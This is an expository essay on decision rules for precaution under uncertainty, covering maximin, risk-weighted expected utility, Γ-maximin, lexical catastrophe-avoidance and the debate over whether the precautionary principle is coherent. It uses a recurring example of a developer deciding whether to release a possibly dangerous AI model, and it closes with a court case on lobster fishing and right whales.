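2. The worst case is highly improbable, but bad enough that eliminating it is worthwhile on expected value.
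3. The probability distribution has a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
4. Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours caution. An analyst who knows the shape of a fat tail can include it in an expected-value calculation. Only the fourth condition clearly requires a different rule.

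Even then, Sunstein thinks regulators should look at the size of the payoffs. In his 2024 article, he imagines a new technology that would produce net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, with no known probabilities. Regulators following maximin would ban it to avoid losing $10 million. Under minimax regret, they would allow it, because the regret from a mistaken ban is 200 times as large as the regret from a mistaken approval. A ban would have the higher expected value only if the probability of the bad outcome were above 99.5%.

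Sunstein also compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first, which is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. He proposes a rough cost-benefit test based on how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and how much people would give up to avoid it. The test requires estimates of how much better or worse the outcomes are, but not their probabilities.

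His article gives three warnings about eliminating the worst case. The first concerns high costs. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of occurring. Under maximin, the society would spend money on the catastrophes first, and preventing even one might leave nothing for a hazard that is very likely to occur.

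The second warning is that choosing by the worst case alone can mean losing very large benefits, which Sunstein calls "miracles". In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), the legal scholar Arden Rowell argues that regulators have careful methods for catastrophes but none for extreme benefits, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne disease. Rowell attributes some of this imbalance to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. Maximin makes the imbalance part of the rule, since no possible benefit can outweigh a slightly worse worst case.

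The third warning is that precautions may carry uncertain risks of their own. Maximin favours holding the model only because holding is assumed to be safe. It would favour safeguarded release if holding could cause a loss above 200.

Judgements about the drawbacks of a precaution can also become outdated. Jon Elster argued in 1983 that maximin was the right rule for nuclear power, assuming that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Sunstein considers the example badly out of date. He notes that Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as no more than "interesting side options", and asks what implicit probability lay behind that remark. A decision-maker using a rule without probabilities can still rely on them when deciding which options and outcomes to consider.

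Sunstein supports strong protective measures where the probability of catastrophe is truly unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He accepts that this will sometimes mean taking too many precautions. He also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually put some bounds on a probability.

### Giving the worst case more weight

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion (deciding pessimistically because there are no precise probabilities) from risk avoidance (giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known). She argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for both Rawls's principle and the precautionary principle. Either attitude can support paying more attention to the worst case without ignoring the other outcomes.

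Her formal rule is risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two possible outcomes it works like this:

Risk-weighted value = worse payoff + *R*(probability of the better outcome) × (better payoff − worse payoff)

The function *R* represents the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If *R*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A cautious developer might use *R*(*q*) = *q*², which reduces the weight on the better outcome. The release example then gives these values:

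| Option | At 1% danger | At 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 78.1 | 56.4 | −7.3 | −296 |
| Release with safeguards | 74.4 | 68.9 | 52.7 | −20.8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone agreed that the probability of danger was 2%, ambiguity aversion would give no reason for extra caution, and releasing without the safeguards would have the higher expected value. The risk-avoidant developer would still add them. So anyone who thinks the case for precaution should survive learning the exact probability has a reason to prefer Buchak's account.

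The rule also avoids Harsanyi's objection. With this *R*, a small chance of the worst outcome counts for about twice its probability. A one in ten million chance of a crash counts as roughly two in ten million, so the traveller can take the job in Chicago. Buchak makes a similar case about climate policy in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, giving more weight to a policy's worse consequences but still counting the costs of precaution. Her argument depends partly on how to choose for future people whose attitudes to risk are unknown.

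Risk-weighted expected utility becomes maximin when *R* gives no weight to the better outcome unless it is certain. But maximin is indifferent between a 1% and a 20% chance of the same disaster, because the worst case is the same. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) shows that a rule can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still prefer the smaller chance of disaster.

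A risk-avoidant developer still needs to know the probability of danger, however. With *R*(*q*) = *q*², plain release is best if that probability is below about 1.2%, safeguarded release is best from there to about 15.5%, and holding is best above that. Since the evidence allows anything from 1% to 20%, any of the three options could be best, whereas only two could be best under expected value.

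## Can worst-case reasoning be confined to real ties?

Maximin ignores probabilities, while expected value and Buchak's rule need a single probability for each outcome. The evidence in the release example falls between these extremes because it only narrows the probability of danger to between 1% and 20%. Several decision rules use such a range by calculating expected values at every probability within it. They then apply worst-case reasoning only to what remains unsettled.

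### Ellsberg's urn

The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version in which an urn contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet on the right colour pays 10. Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person might prefer betting on black to betting on red, but also prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow".

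No single set of odds fits both preferences. The first implies that black is more likely than red, and the second implies that red is more likely than black. A set of probabilities does fit them. The chance of black is exactly one third in every member of the set, while the chance of red can be anything from zero to two thirds, with yellow making up the rest. The bets then have these expected values:

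| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 | 6.7 |
| Black or yellow | 3.3 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Someone who compares the lowest values will make Ellsberg's choices, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein think are a mistake. In ordinary life, avoiding unknown odds is sensible because the person offering a bet may have rigged it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people carry this habit over to urns that nobody has rigged.

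### Three rules for a set of probabilities

Comparing lowest expected values is the rule known as Γ-maximin:

Γ-maximin score(option) = lowest expected value of the option across the set of probabilities

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin discussed Γ-maximin in 1982, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a formal foundation in 1989. It is the same as maximin if the set contains every possible probability, and the same as maximising expected value if the set contains only one.

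The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test, which allows a decision-maker to choose any E-admissible option, meaning any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Critics object that this often leaves too many options open. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) points out that Γ-maximin usually selects just one, even under complete ignorance.

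Levi and others have therefore combined the two. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls the combination E + Γ and presents it as a way to reconcile precaution with weighing costs and benefits. The decision-maker first discards every option that is not E-admissible, then uses Γ-maximin to choose among the rest. In the release example this gives:

| Option | Lowest expected value | E-admissible? |
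|---|---|---|
| Release | −120 | Yes, best below about 2.4% |
| Release with safeguards | 24 | Yes, best above about 2.4% |
| Hold | 0 | No |

E-admissibility allows the developer to release the model with or without safeguards. Γ-maximin and the two-step rule both require the safeguards. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 1% and 2%, release without safeguards would have the highest expected value throughout that range, and all three rules would select it. Worst-case reasoning would then have no effect, because there would be no tie.

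Γ-maximin and the two-step rule agree here because every option has its lowest expected value when the probability of danger is 20%. Γ-maximin therefore picks the option with the highest expected value at 20%, and that option is E-admissible by definition. The two rules can disagree only when different options do worst at different probabilities, as happens when a precaution has risks of its own.

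### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose a developer has money for one project, and the probability *p* that a new kind of AI model is dangerous lies between 10% and 50%. Project A builds a product on the new model, gaining 100 if it is harmless and losing 200 if it is dangerous. Project B builds defences against such models, losing 50 if they are harmless and gaining 250 if they are dangerous. Option C leaves the money in the bank and earns 10. The expected value of A is 100 − 300*p*, and that of B is −50 + 300*p*.

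| Option | At 10% danger | At 25% | At 50% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | −50 | −50 |
| B | −20 | 25 | 100 | −20 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Γ-maximin selects C. But C is not best under any probability in the range, since A is better than C at probabilities below 30% and B is better than C at probabilities above 20%. The two-step rule discards C and then selects B, whose lowest expected value is higher than A's.

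The case for discarding C is clearest if the developer can divide the money. Putting half into A and half into B would earn 25 whether the model is harmless or dangerous, which is better than the 10 from C. Γ-maximin and the two-step rule would both select the equal split. Even if the projects are indivisible, tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 25, whatever the probability that the model is dangerous. Troffaes uses a similar mixture of two options to question whether a third should count as optimal.

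A less demanding rule, called maximality, rejects an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value under every probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare it with Γ-maximin and E-admissibility in a 2003 conference paper. Maximality keeps C, because neither A nor B has a higher expected value than C under every probability. This seems reasonable if the developer cannot split the money and is unwilling to stake its future on a coin toss, since choosing B then means giving up a certain gain of 10 for a project that could lose 50.

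A small change in a payoff can also change which option the two-step rule selects. If the bank paid 24, the rule would still reject C and select B, even though B's expected value could be as low as −20. If the bank paid 26, C would be the best option at a 25% probability of danger, so it would become E-admissible and the rule would select it.

The choice also depends on which options are available. Without A, the developer would choose C over B, because both would be E-admissible and C's lowest value is higher. Adding A makes the developer switch to B, even though A is not chosen. A committee that compared the options two at a time would end up with C whatever order it used, while one that considered all three together would choose B.

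Minimax regret has the same defect, if it is one. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a person seeking a robust choice may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions, because how robust an option is depends on the alternatives. This fits the example, where C looks poor only once A and B together cover the whole range. In practice, however, this dependence gives considerable influence to whoever draws up the list of options.

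### Avoiding catastrophe first

The two-step rule lets precaution choose only among options that have already passed an expected-value test. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors have proposed the reverse order. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, states their rule precisely. Each option gets two scores:

- Catastrophe score = −(probability of catastrophe)
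- Ordinary score = expected value of the option's other costs and benefits

The option with the higher catastrophe score wins, and the ordinary scores matter only if the catastrophe scores are equal. Philosophers call this priority lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

In the release example, the result depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If a loss must exceed 500 to count, only plain release risks a catastrophe. Safeguarded release and holding the model tie at zero risk, and safeguarded release wins because it has the higher expected value. If a loss of 200 also counts, the developer must hold the model.

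If the evidence narrows the range to between 1% and 2%, the two orders give different results. The two-step rule selects plain release, which carries a small chance of losing 1000 but has an advantage in expected value of between 3.6 and 11.8. The lexical rule still requires the safeguards. If the safeguards had a one in a million chance of failing and causing a loss of 1000, the lexical rule would require holding instead, and the developer would lose an expected gain of more than 70. That chance of failure would hardly affect the two-step rule.

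To illustrate the problem, Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in a pandemic. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown the number of patients needing intensive care will stay one below the number the government regards as catastrophic, and that the economic benefits of staying open justify this. An unreliable expert then predicts one more patient, which would bring the total to the catastrophic number. If the government gives this prediction any chance of being right, no economic benefit can justify staying open.

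Making the threshold vague does not solve the problem. Suppose each policy in a long series adds one patient and some economic gain to the one before. If one patient never makes the difference between a tolerable outcome and a catastrophe, each policy can be better than its predecessor. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic and the first clearly is not, so the first is better than the last, and the preferences are cyclic. If the government instead rules out both policies whenever a case is unclear, it cannot act in those cases.

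Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may have a natural threshold. Stefánsson replies that the same difficulty then arises with probabilities. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but under the lexical rule, a physicist who gave their arguments any weight would have had to abandon the experiment. If the rule ignored probabilities below some cut-off, the problem would recur at the cut-off.

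The rule's defenders reply that it may lead to better decisions in practice than a calculation that requires precise probabilities nobody has. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, also extend the model to cases with several possible catastrophes, so that avoiding one does not automatically use up all the resources. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the decision-maker minimises their expected number.

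The two-step rule can lead someone to accept a real chance of disaster for a modest gain if that option has the higher expected value throughout the range, while the lexical rule can lead them to give up an unlimited gain to avoid a minute chance of disaster. Stewart notes that some people will reject both rules because they think a large enough advantage in security should justify some loss in expected value, and a large enough advantage in expected value should justify some loss in security. He does not know whether anyone can make that view precise and coherent.

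### Plans that change when information arrives

Γ-maximin also runs into difficulty when people learn things between decisions. Suppose someone will win 10 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it isn't, they will be told so and can then bet on black or red for a prize of 10. Before the draw, the best plan under Γ-maximin is to bet on red, because winning on red or yellow is worth 6.7 whatever the urn contains.

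Once the person learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between one third and one, and the chance of red is between zero and two thirds. A bet on black is now worth at least 3.3, while a bet on red might be worth nothing, because yellow balls can no longer make up for a shortage of red ones. Γ-maximin therefore recommends switching to black.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe two awkward consequences. A person who does not foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the chance to follow the original plan, then abandon it. They end up with a bet on black or yellow that they could have had without the fee. A person who does foresee the switch would pay up to 3.3 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, the published version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper, concludes that most economists would regard such behaviour as absurd or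 irrational.

The developer choosing between projects A, B and C could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it can buy a test that gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether the new model is harmless or dangerous. The best plan is to choose A if the model passes and B if it fails. This plan is worth 40 if the model is harmless and 70 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is at least 43 across the range.

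After a pass, the probability of danger is between 6.9% and 40%. After a failure, it is between 14.3% and 60%. The lowest expected values of the options are then:

| Option | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −80 |
| B | −29.3 | −7.1 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

Γ-maximin selects C after either result. A developer that paid 20 for the test, expecting to use the result, would be sure to lose 10, when it could have been sure of gaining 10 without the test.

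The original release example avoids this inconsistency because no option does better at the highest probability of danger than at a lower one, and this stays true after any test result. A developer using Γ-maximin therefore behaves throughout like someone who started with a 20% probability of danger and updated it in the ordinary way. The inconsistency can arise when caution might also turn out badly.

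### Is the inconsistency irrational?

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts that it is irrational to pay for a plan and then unwittingly abandon it. But he defends a person who foresees that information would make them abandon their plan and so refuses it. In the urn example, hearing about the ball provides information but also takes away the person's ability to ensure that they will bet on red. Someone who refuses to listen may value the information but value that ability more. If people could bind themselves to a complete plan in advance, information could never make them worse off, because they could always plan to ignore it.

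Siniscalchi argues that people can fully have any two of three things they might want from a theory of choice, but not all three. The three are having any attitude toward unknown probabilities, deciding only on the basis of what can still happen, and carrying out plans made earlier.

Always keeping to the original plan can also lead to strange behaviour. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine a person who can pay a fee before the draw to raise the prize for yellow from zero to 10. Under Γ-maximin, it is worth paying up to 3.3. Someone who pays should plan to bet on red if the ball is not yellow, while someone who does not pay should plan to bet on black. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, both face the same choice with the same information, yet they bet differently because of money that one of them has already spent. Siniscalchi shares some of their unease about this approach, although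 he does not think it is logically inconsistent.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the supposed conflict depends on a hidden assumption about what people expect to learn. His example has the same structure as the urn. An investor knows that a new drug has a one in three chance of a "regular" cure rate, but has no idea how the remaining probability divides between a good rate and a bad one. The usual argument assumes she expects to learn only whether the rate is bad. If she thinks the company might instead publish full results, or nothing, her plan has to cover those possibilities too, and her later preferences need not contradict it.

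Hill argues that if a person knows exactly what she will learn, consistency restricts the set of probabilities she can have. The set must be "rectangular", which means that any probability of bad performance she considers possible can be combined with any probability she considers possible for regular performance given that it is not bad. A person with a rectangular set does not reverse her plans. Hill also proves that information never has negative value if agreeing to receive it leaves the person with a set of probabilities contained in the set she would otherwise have had. On his account, people turn down information only when accepting it would compromise other information they expected to get.

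This works well where one report replaces another, but it is less convincing for the urn. The person knows that a third of the balls are black, and the only rectangular sets that are consistent with this fact contain a single probability for each colour. Someone who agrees to hear whether the ball is yellow must therefore either stop treating the mix of red and yellow as unknown or stop believing that exactly a third of the balls are black. In one of Hill's illustrations, the one in three chance of regular performance becomes a range from about 13% to 80% once the investor agrees to receive the information. Hill accepts that the investor's beliefs can depend on this choice, but hearing about a ball doesn't change the mix of colours in the urn.

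### Does the two-step rule escape?

The two-step rule handles the developer's test correctly. C is not E-admissible after either result, so the developer discards it and compares A with B. A has the higher lowest value after a pass, and B does after a failure. This is what the original plan required, so the developer benefits from the test.

But the two-step rule is still inconsistent in the urn example. Both before and after the news, red is the best bet under some of the open probabilities and black is the best under others, so the person discards neither. They then apply Γ-maximin to the pair, switch from red to black, and have the same reason to refuse the information. The two-step rule is equivalent to Γ-maximin whenever every option is E-admissible. Confining worst-case reasoning to real ties therefore removes some of the inconsistencies, but not those that arise within the ties.

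E-admissibility on its own never forces the person to switch, because it permits either bet at both stages. Teddy Seidenfeld preferred it to Γ-maximin for sequential decisions. But it also allows a careless person to switch, and it provides no way to break the tie.

One solution is to apply the two-step rule once, to complete plans, and then carry out the chosen plan. In the urn example, this means deciding in advance to bet on red. Before running a test, a developer could announce what it will do after each possible result. The two-step rule is better suited to this than Γ-maximin because it selects only plans that are best under some probability in the set. If a plan is best under a given probability, each of its later steps is still best once that probability is updated on the new information. The developer may have to take a step that looks wrong in a fresh worst-case calculation, but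 it will never have to take one that is inferior under every updated probability in the set.

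## Is the precautionary principle a coherent rule?

The rules in the last two sections are precise enough to apply to a table of payoffs. The precautionary principle usually appears in treaties and declarations that leave much of the necessary detail open. Three texts show how far the versions differ. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration came from a 1992 United Nations conference. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to demanding proof of no harm.

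| Version | Trigger | What it requires | Burden and standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | No burden assigned; full certainty is not needed for action |
| Wingspread | Threats of harm to health or the environment, however serious | Precautionary measures, even if some causal links are unproven | Burden on whoever proposes the activity; no standard given |
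| World Charter | Possible harmful effects that nobody fully understands | The activity should not proceed | In effect, the proponent must show that the effects are fully understood |

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, treats the Rio wording as partly a claim about the burden of proof. More exactly, the wording limits the standard of proof, since opponents of a measure cannot insist on certainty, but it does not specify what level of proof short of certainty is enough.

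In the release example, the World Charter version would require the developer to hold the model back. Under Wingspread, the developer would have to take some precaution, and releasing with safeguards might be enough. Under Rio, the developer could not skip the safeguards merely because the danger was unproven, but would have to add them only if they were cost-effective. They are cost-effective when the probability of danger is above about 2.4%. The evidence doesn't settle whether it is, so the Rio version rules out a bad argument for inaction but doesn't break the tie.

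### Gardiner's core version

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, meant to cover the cases where most people agree that precaution is necessary. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it applies maximin only when the threats are realistic and Rawls's three conditions hold: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks disputes about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions are met, such as which outcomes count as unacceptable, and not about the principle itself.

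This version doesn't apply to the original release example, because the developer cares about the possible gain of 80 from safeguarded release. Its narrowness makes it plausible but also leaves most regulatory decisions to some other rule.

Even in a suitable case, people may disagree about which option is the precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Treating the lake with iron acetate would harm the land animals that drink from it, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake would survive only with the treatment, recover without it, or die either way.

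| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because in the worst case the lake is doomed and treating it would also harm animals, whereas minimax regret selects treatment. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary choice, but Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. An instruction to "take precautions" does not specify which rule to use.

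### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson used two proofs to argue that no reasonable version of the precautionary principle can serve as a decision rule, because each conflicts with more basic requirements of rational choice.

The first result concerns a version of the principle that considers only the chance of catastrophe. It prefers the option less likely to cause one and ranks options equally if their chances are the same. Suppose two options each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. One has an 8% chance of killing a thousand people and a 2% chance of killing a million, and the other has these chances reversed. The rule ranks them equally, but the second is clearly worse. The rule therefore violates the requirement that, other things being equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely. This result is not very damaging, since a defender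 of precaution can break such ties by comparing how bad the catastrophes are.

The other result uses a weaker condition that Peterson thought every advocate of precaution would accept. If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible, the safer option must be preferred. Peterson showed that this conflicts with three requirements taken together. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes them in words:

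- **Dominance:** an option that is at least as good in every state, and better in one, is preferable.
- **Total order:** the decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a slightly worse one, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.

The argument that the precautionary principle is incoherent depends mainly on the Archimedean condition. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the condition with an option that has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the option worse. Moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 offsets this exactly, so the expected value is zero both before the two changes and after them.

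If losing 10 is a catastrophe, the change reduces its probability from 25% to 15%. Someone who accepts the trade must regard the two options as equally good, but the precautionary condition requires them to prefer the safer one. Peterson concludes that precaution is the requirement to give up, because the others are fundamental.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the theorem but disputes its premises. One objection is that the theorem assumes a known list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when people may not know what could go wrong. Nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of chlorofluorocarbons, for example. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that the theorem makes no assumption about what the decision-maker knows, and requires only that the outcomes and their likelihoods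 could be ranked, perhaps with more information. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihoods, but not for how good or bad the outcomes are.

His more important objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that people cannot measure them against each other. Calling an outcome catastrophic means that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it. The Archimedean condition assumes that they can, so anyone who accepts the precautionary principle has already rejected that condition. In a further reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) argues that the theorem only identifies where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. People who accept the precautionary principle are therefore not incoherent for violating a condition they never held.

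He also objects that Peterson's precautionary condition is based only on the most likely catastrophe for each option. Suppose a repair team can fix a leak at a nuclear plant in two ways. The first would kill the team in a single scenario with a 10% probability, and the second would kill them in eight scenarios, each with a probability of about 5%. Comparing 10% with 5% favours the second method, although its total risk of death is about four times as high.

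### Stewart's proof

Stewart aims to show that the conflict survives without Peterson's stronger assumptions. He asks only which options are acceptable in a given choice, instead of ranking them from best to worst. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good or because they are incomparable. He also allows some likelihoods to be incomparable.

Suppose that a developer can train a model by either of two methods, with these chances of each result:

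| Method | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Cure for many cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Y | 3% | 7% | 90% |

Assume that none of these chances is negligible and that 3% is "sufficiently more" than 1%. Stewart's precautionary condition makes Y unacceptable in a choice between the two. His trade-off condition requires only that somewhere, among all possible choices, there is one pair like this in which the riskier option is still acceptable. The proof that they conflict is short:

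1. By the trade-off condition, there is a pair X and Y with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of them catastrophic. Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to the catastrophe, but is still acceptable.
2. Since the catastrophe is the same for both, neither option has a worse one. Its probability is not negligible under either option.
3. The precautionary condition therefore applies to this pair, and makes Y unacceptable.
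4. Y is both acceptable and unacceptable, which is a contradiction.

The proof does not use dominance or a complete ranking. It also does not require any benefit to offset the added risk exactly, which answers an objection from the philosopher Daniel Steel. He had argued that people could only choose arbitrarily how much extra risk of catastrophe would exactly cancel a given benefit. Stewart's version of the condition also avoids the nuclear repair example, because it adds up all the scenarios that lead to the same catastrophe.

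But the proof is short because the two conditions are almost direct opposites: one rules out the riskier option in every pair of this kind, and the other allows it in at least one. Boyer-Kassem's main point therefore still holds, since a person can consistently refuse every such trade by following the lexical rule described in the previous section.

Stewart shows that incommensurability is a poor defence of this refusal. If nobody could compare a catastrophe with a cure for cancer, the natural conclusion would be that both methods were acceptable, but the precautionary condition allows only X. Its defenders must instead make the stronger claim that avoiding catastrophe takes priority over other values.

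Gardiner's core version avoids the contradiction differently. It applies only when there are no reliable probabilities, and even if it did apply, maximin would rank X and Y equally because their worst outcomes are the same. So Peterson was wrong to think that every version of the principle implies his condition. Stewart himself proposes the two-step rule, which puts trade-offs before precaution.

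### Does precaution forbid everything?

Peterson argues that precaution conflicts with other principles, whereas Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that it conflicts with itself. He accepts weak versions such as Rio but objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Since regulation creates possible risks too, this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

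Some of these risks come from losing a benefit. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from unsafe ones but delays treatments that would have saved lives. Other risks come from substitutes, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal.

The cost of a regulation may also harm health, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Around 2001, US officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from six a year to more than a hundred. Sunstein notes that, on a pessimistic estimate of how lost income affects mortality, spending $200 million could cause as many as 30 deaths. He acknowledges that this effect is disputed, but anyone who applies the principle to speculative evidence of harm from arsenic must also consider such evidence of harm from the regulation.

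Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They may give losses more weight than missed gains, or assume that nature is safer than technology.

A defender could reply that the official texts restrict "activities", and that leaving things alone is not an activity. This would avoid the contradiction, but it would turn the principle into a rule that protects the status quo. It would allow withholding a vaccine during an epidemic, however many people died as a result.

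### Steel's reply

Steel offers a better answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), arguing that a usable version of the principle must specify how serious the harm has to be, how much evidence of it is needed and what precaution should follow. One version, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, would phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe.

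Steel also requires precautions to be proportional, which involves two tests. A precaution fails the consistency test if the version of the principle used to justify it would also count against it. The efficiency test then favours the less costly of the precautions that remain.

*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes how Sunstein's strong version of the principle leads to paralysis in climate policy, since unchecked emissions could cause many deaths and cutting them could reduce many people's well-being. The version that Boyer-Kassem quotes applies only to catastrophic harms with a plausible mechanism. Unchecked warming meets this standard, but the harms of a gradually introduced carbon tax probably do not, so the principle can support the tax without also opposing it. An immediate ban on all fossil fuels might fail the consistency test, because it could disrupt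 food supplies badly enough to cause a famine.

Nuclear power is a harder case, because a reactor accident and climate change could both be catastrophic. Replacing the reactors with coal plants would fail the consistency test. But a country might be able to replace them with wind and solar power, or keep them running under stricter safety rules. If both options passed, the efficiency test would favour the cheaper one. Steel's reply works well here because the apparent paralysis came from considering too few options.

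Now suppose the country can choose only between reactors and coal. Both have a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, so restricting either in favour of the other fails the consistency test. The government could make the principle consistent by counting only global damage as catastrophic, which would restrict coal and permit reactors. It could instead count only sudden disasters, which would restrict reactors and permit coal. Both versions pass the consistency test, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

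To choose between them, the government would have to compare how likely and how severe the two harms are. Sunstein recommends this weighing of risks in place of the strong principle. The rule Steel later proposed with Paul Bartha, which minimises the expected number of equally bad catastrophes, also requires probabilities. Steel therefore refutes the claim that precaution always forbids everything, but his tests cannot settle a choice between two catastrophic risks when no safer option exists.

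### A court rejects worst-case assumptions

Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to what risk assessors believe. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in a London drug trial were given the antibody TGN1412 at almost the same time and became critically ill. Peterson thinks a ban on such trials would be wrong, because there is no other way to learn whether drugs are safe. But if the researchers had presumed the drug dangerous until they had good evidence otherwise, they might have treated one volunteer at a time. Critics reply that giving more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety will distort people's beliefs in the long run.

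A US federal appeals court considered a similar practice in a case about lobster fishing and the North Atlantic right whale, which can die after becoming entangled in fishing ropes. Only about 368 of these whales were left. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to use the best scientific data available to ensure that the activities they authorise are "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species, so the National Marine Fisheries Service had to assess how the lobster fishery affected the whales.

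From 2010 to 2018, only two documented deaths or serious injuries came from entanglements known to have originated in the United States. Investigators could not trace most entanglements to a country, and the Service believed that most deaths went unrecorded. It attributed half of the untraced deaths and half of the unrecorded ones to US fisheries, and concluded that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. The Service acknowledged that its projections very likely overstated the chance that the population would decline, but said it had to give the species "the benefit of the doubt", a phrase from a 1979 congressional report.

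Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Ginsburg (2023) held that the Service was neither required nor allowed to resolve uncertainty in this way. He reasoned that "likely" in the Act means more likely than not, that the best available data are not the most pessimistic, and that a phrase in a congressional report could not change either point.

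The ruling interprets this statute and does not forbid precaution in general. Ginsburg pointed out that Congress asks for precaution explicitly when it wants it, as in the Clean Air Act's requirement of "an adequate margin of safety". He also argued, much as Sunstein does, that there are worst cases on every side, since closing a fishery could destroy thousands of jobs and favouring one protected species could endanger another.

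The court set aside the assessment for the two fisheries because it could not tell what the Service would have concluded without the presumption. It did not decide that the estimate of 46 deaths was wrong. The court also sent a related rule on fishing gear and seasonal closures back to the Service for further explanation, but left the rule in place. The Service expected that rule to cost lobstermen between $50 million and $90 million over six years.

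Ginsburg expected that the Service could make a scientifically defensible prediction in most cases. If it cannot, it has no clear and substantial basis for finding that the effect is reasonably certain to occur, so its own regulations require it to disregard the effect. When the evidence is tied on whether a fishery harms whales, these rules resolve the tie in favour of fishing.

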